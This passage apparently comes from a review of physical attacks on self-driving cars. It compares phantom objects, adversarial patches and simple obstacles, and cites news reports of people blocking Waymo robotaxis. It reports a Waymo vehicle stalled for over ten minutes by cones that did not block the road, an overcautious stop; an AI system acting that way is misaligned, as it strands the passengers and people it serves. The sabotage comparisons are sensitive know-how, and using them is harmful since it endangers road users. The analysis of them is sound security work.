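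Commercial vehicles can also be overcautious. Wan and colleagues describe a video in which a Waymo robotaxi was stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. It called for remote help twice, which made things worse, and a roadside crew eventually had to come. Wan and colleagues suspect the planner was at fault because the car's screen showed the surroundings correctly, but there was no official explanation.

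Phantoms have little advantage over real objects for causing a stop. The mirror phantom described earlier could stop Autoware only briefly, while the boxes stopped it permanently. A laser can hold a vehicle for longer, but costs far more than a box. The main benefit of a phantom is that it leaves nothing on the road to explain the stop. The attacker can also make it appear suddenly in front of a fast vehicle. Someone could throw a real box onto a motorway too, but other drivers would see it.

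Hiding attacks aim to make a vehicle drive into something, which a plain obstacle can't do, but they also have crude alternatives. A pedestrian behind a large box was almost as hard to detect as one carrying optimised objects. Someone who wants vehicles to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or remove it. A covered or missing sign also endangers human drivers, though, and is likely to be reported. A patch leaves the sign readable to people, so it affects only automated vehicles, if it works, and may stay up longer than a bag.

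### What people have used against robotaxis

News reports describe people interfering with robotaxis in very simple ways. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) reports that people in San Francisco have stood in front of Waymo vehicles or placed traffic cones on their bonnets. Waymo called such incidents "exceedingly rare" compared with its hundreds of thousands of monthly trips.

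The effect can last for minutes. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who blocked a robotaxi in January 2026 and punched its windows for six minutes while three passengers sat inside. The company's support staff told them to stay in the vehicle and did not drive it away remotely. The car drove off by itself once the man had moved far enough away.

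A man in Denver allegedly blocked Waymo vehicles with his own car, surrounded them with cones and threw eggs at them. Cuthbertson reports in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that Waymo attributes at least 30 incidents to him. The company put the cleaning costs at $800 to $2,000 per vehicle and sought charges in seven cases, but the district attorney's office declined to prosecute because it considered the dispute a civil matter.

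These attackers didn't need to know anything about the sensors or software, only that a robotaxi won't drive into a person or past a cone. But they had to be there, in view of the vehicle's cameras, while someone using a patch or a mirror can put it up the night before and leave.

None of these three reports mentions a patch, a laser or a mirror. They are weak evidence about how often anyone has tried such attacks, because a cone on the bonnet is obvious, while a successful patch or laser attack might be recorded as a missed sign or an unexplained stop.
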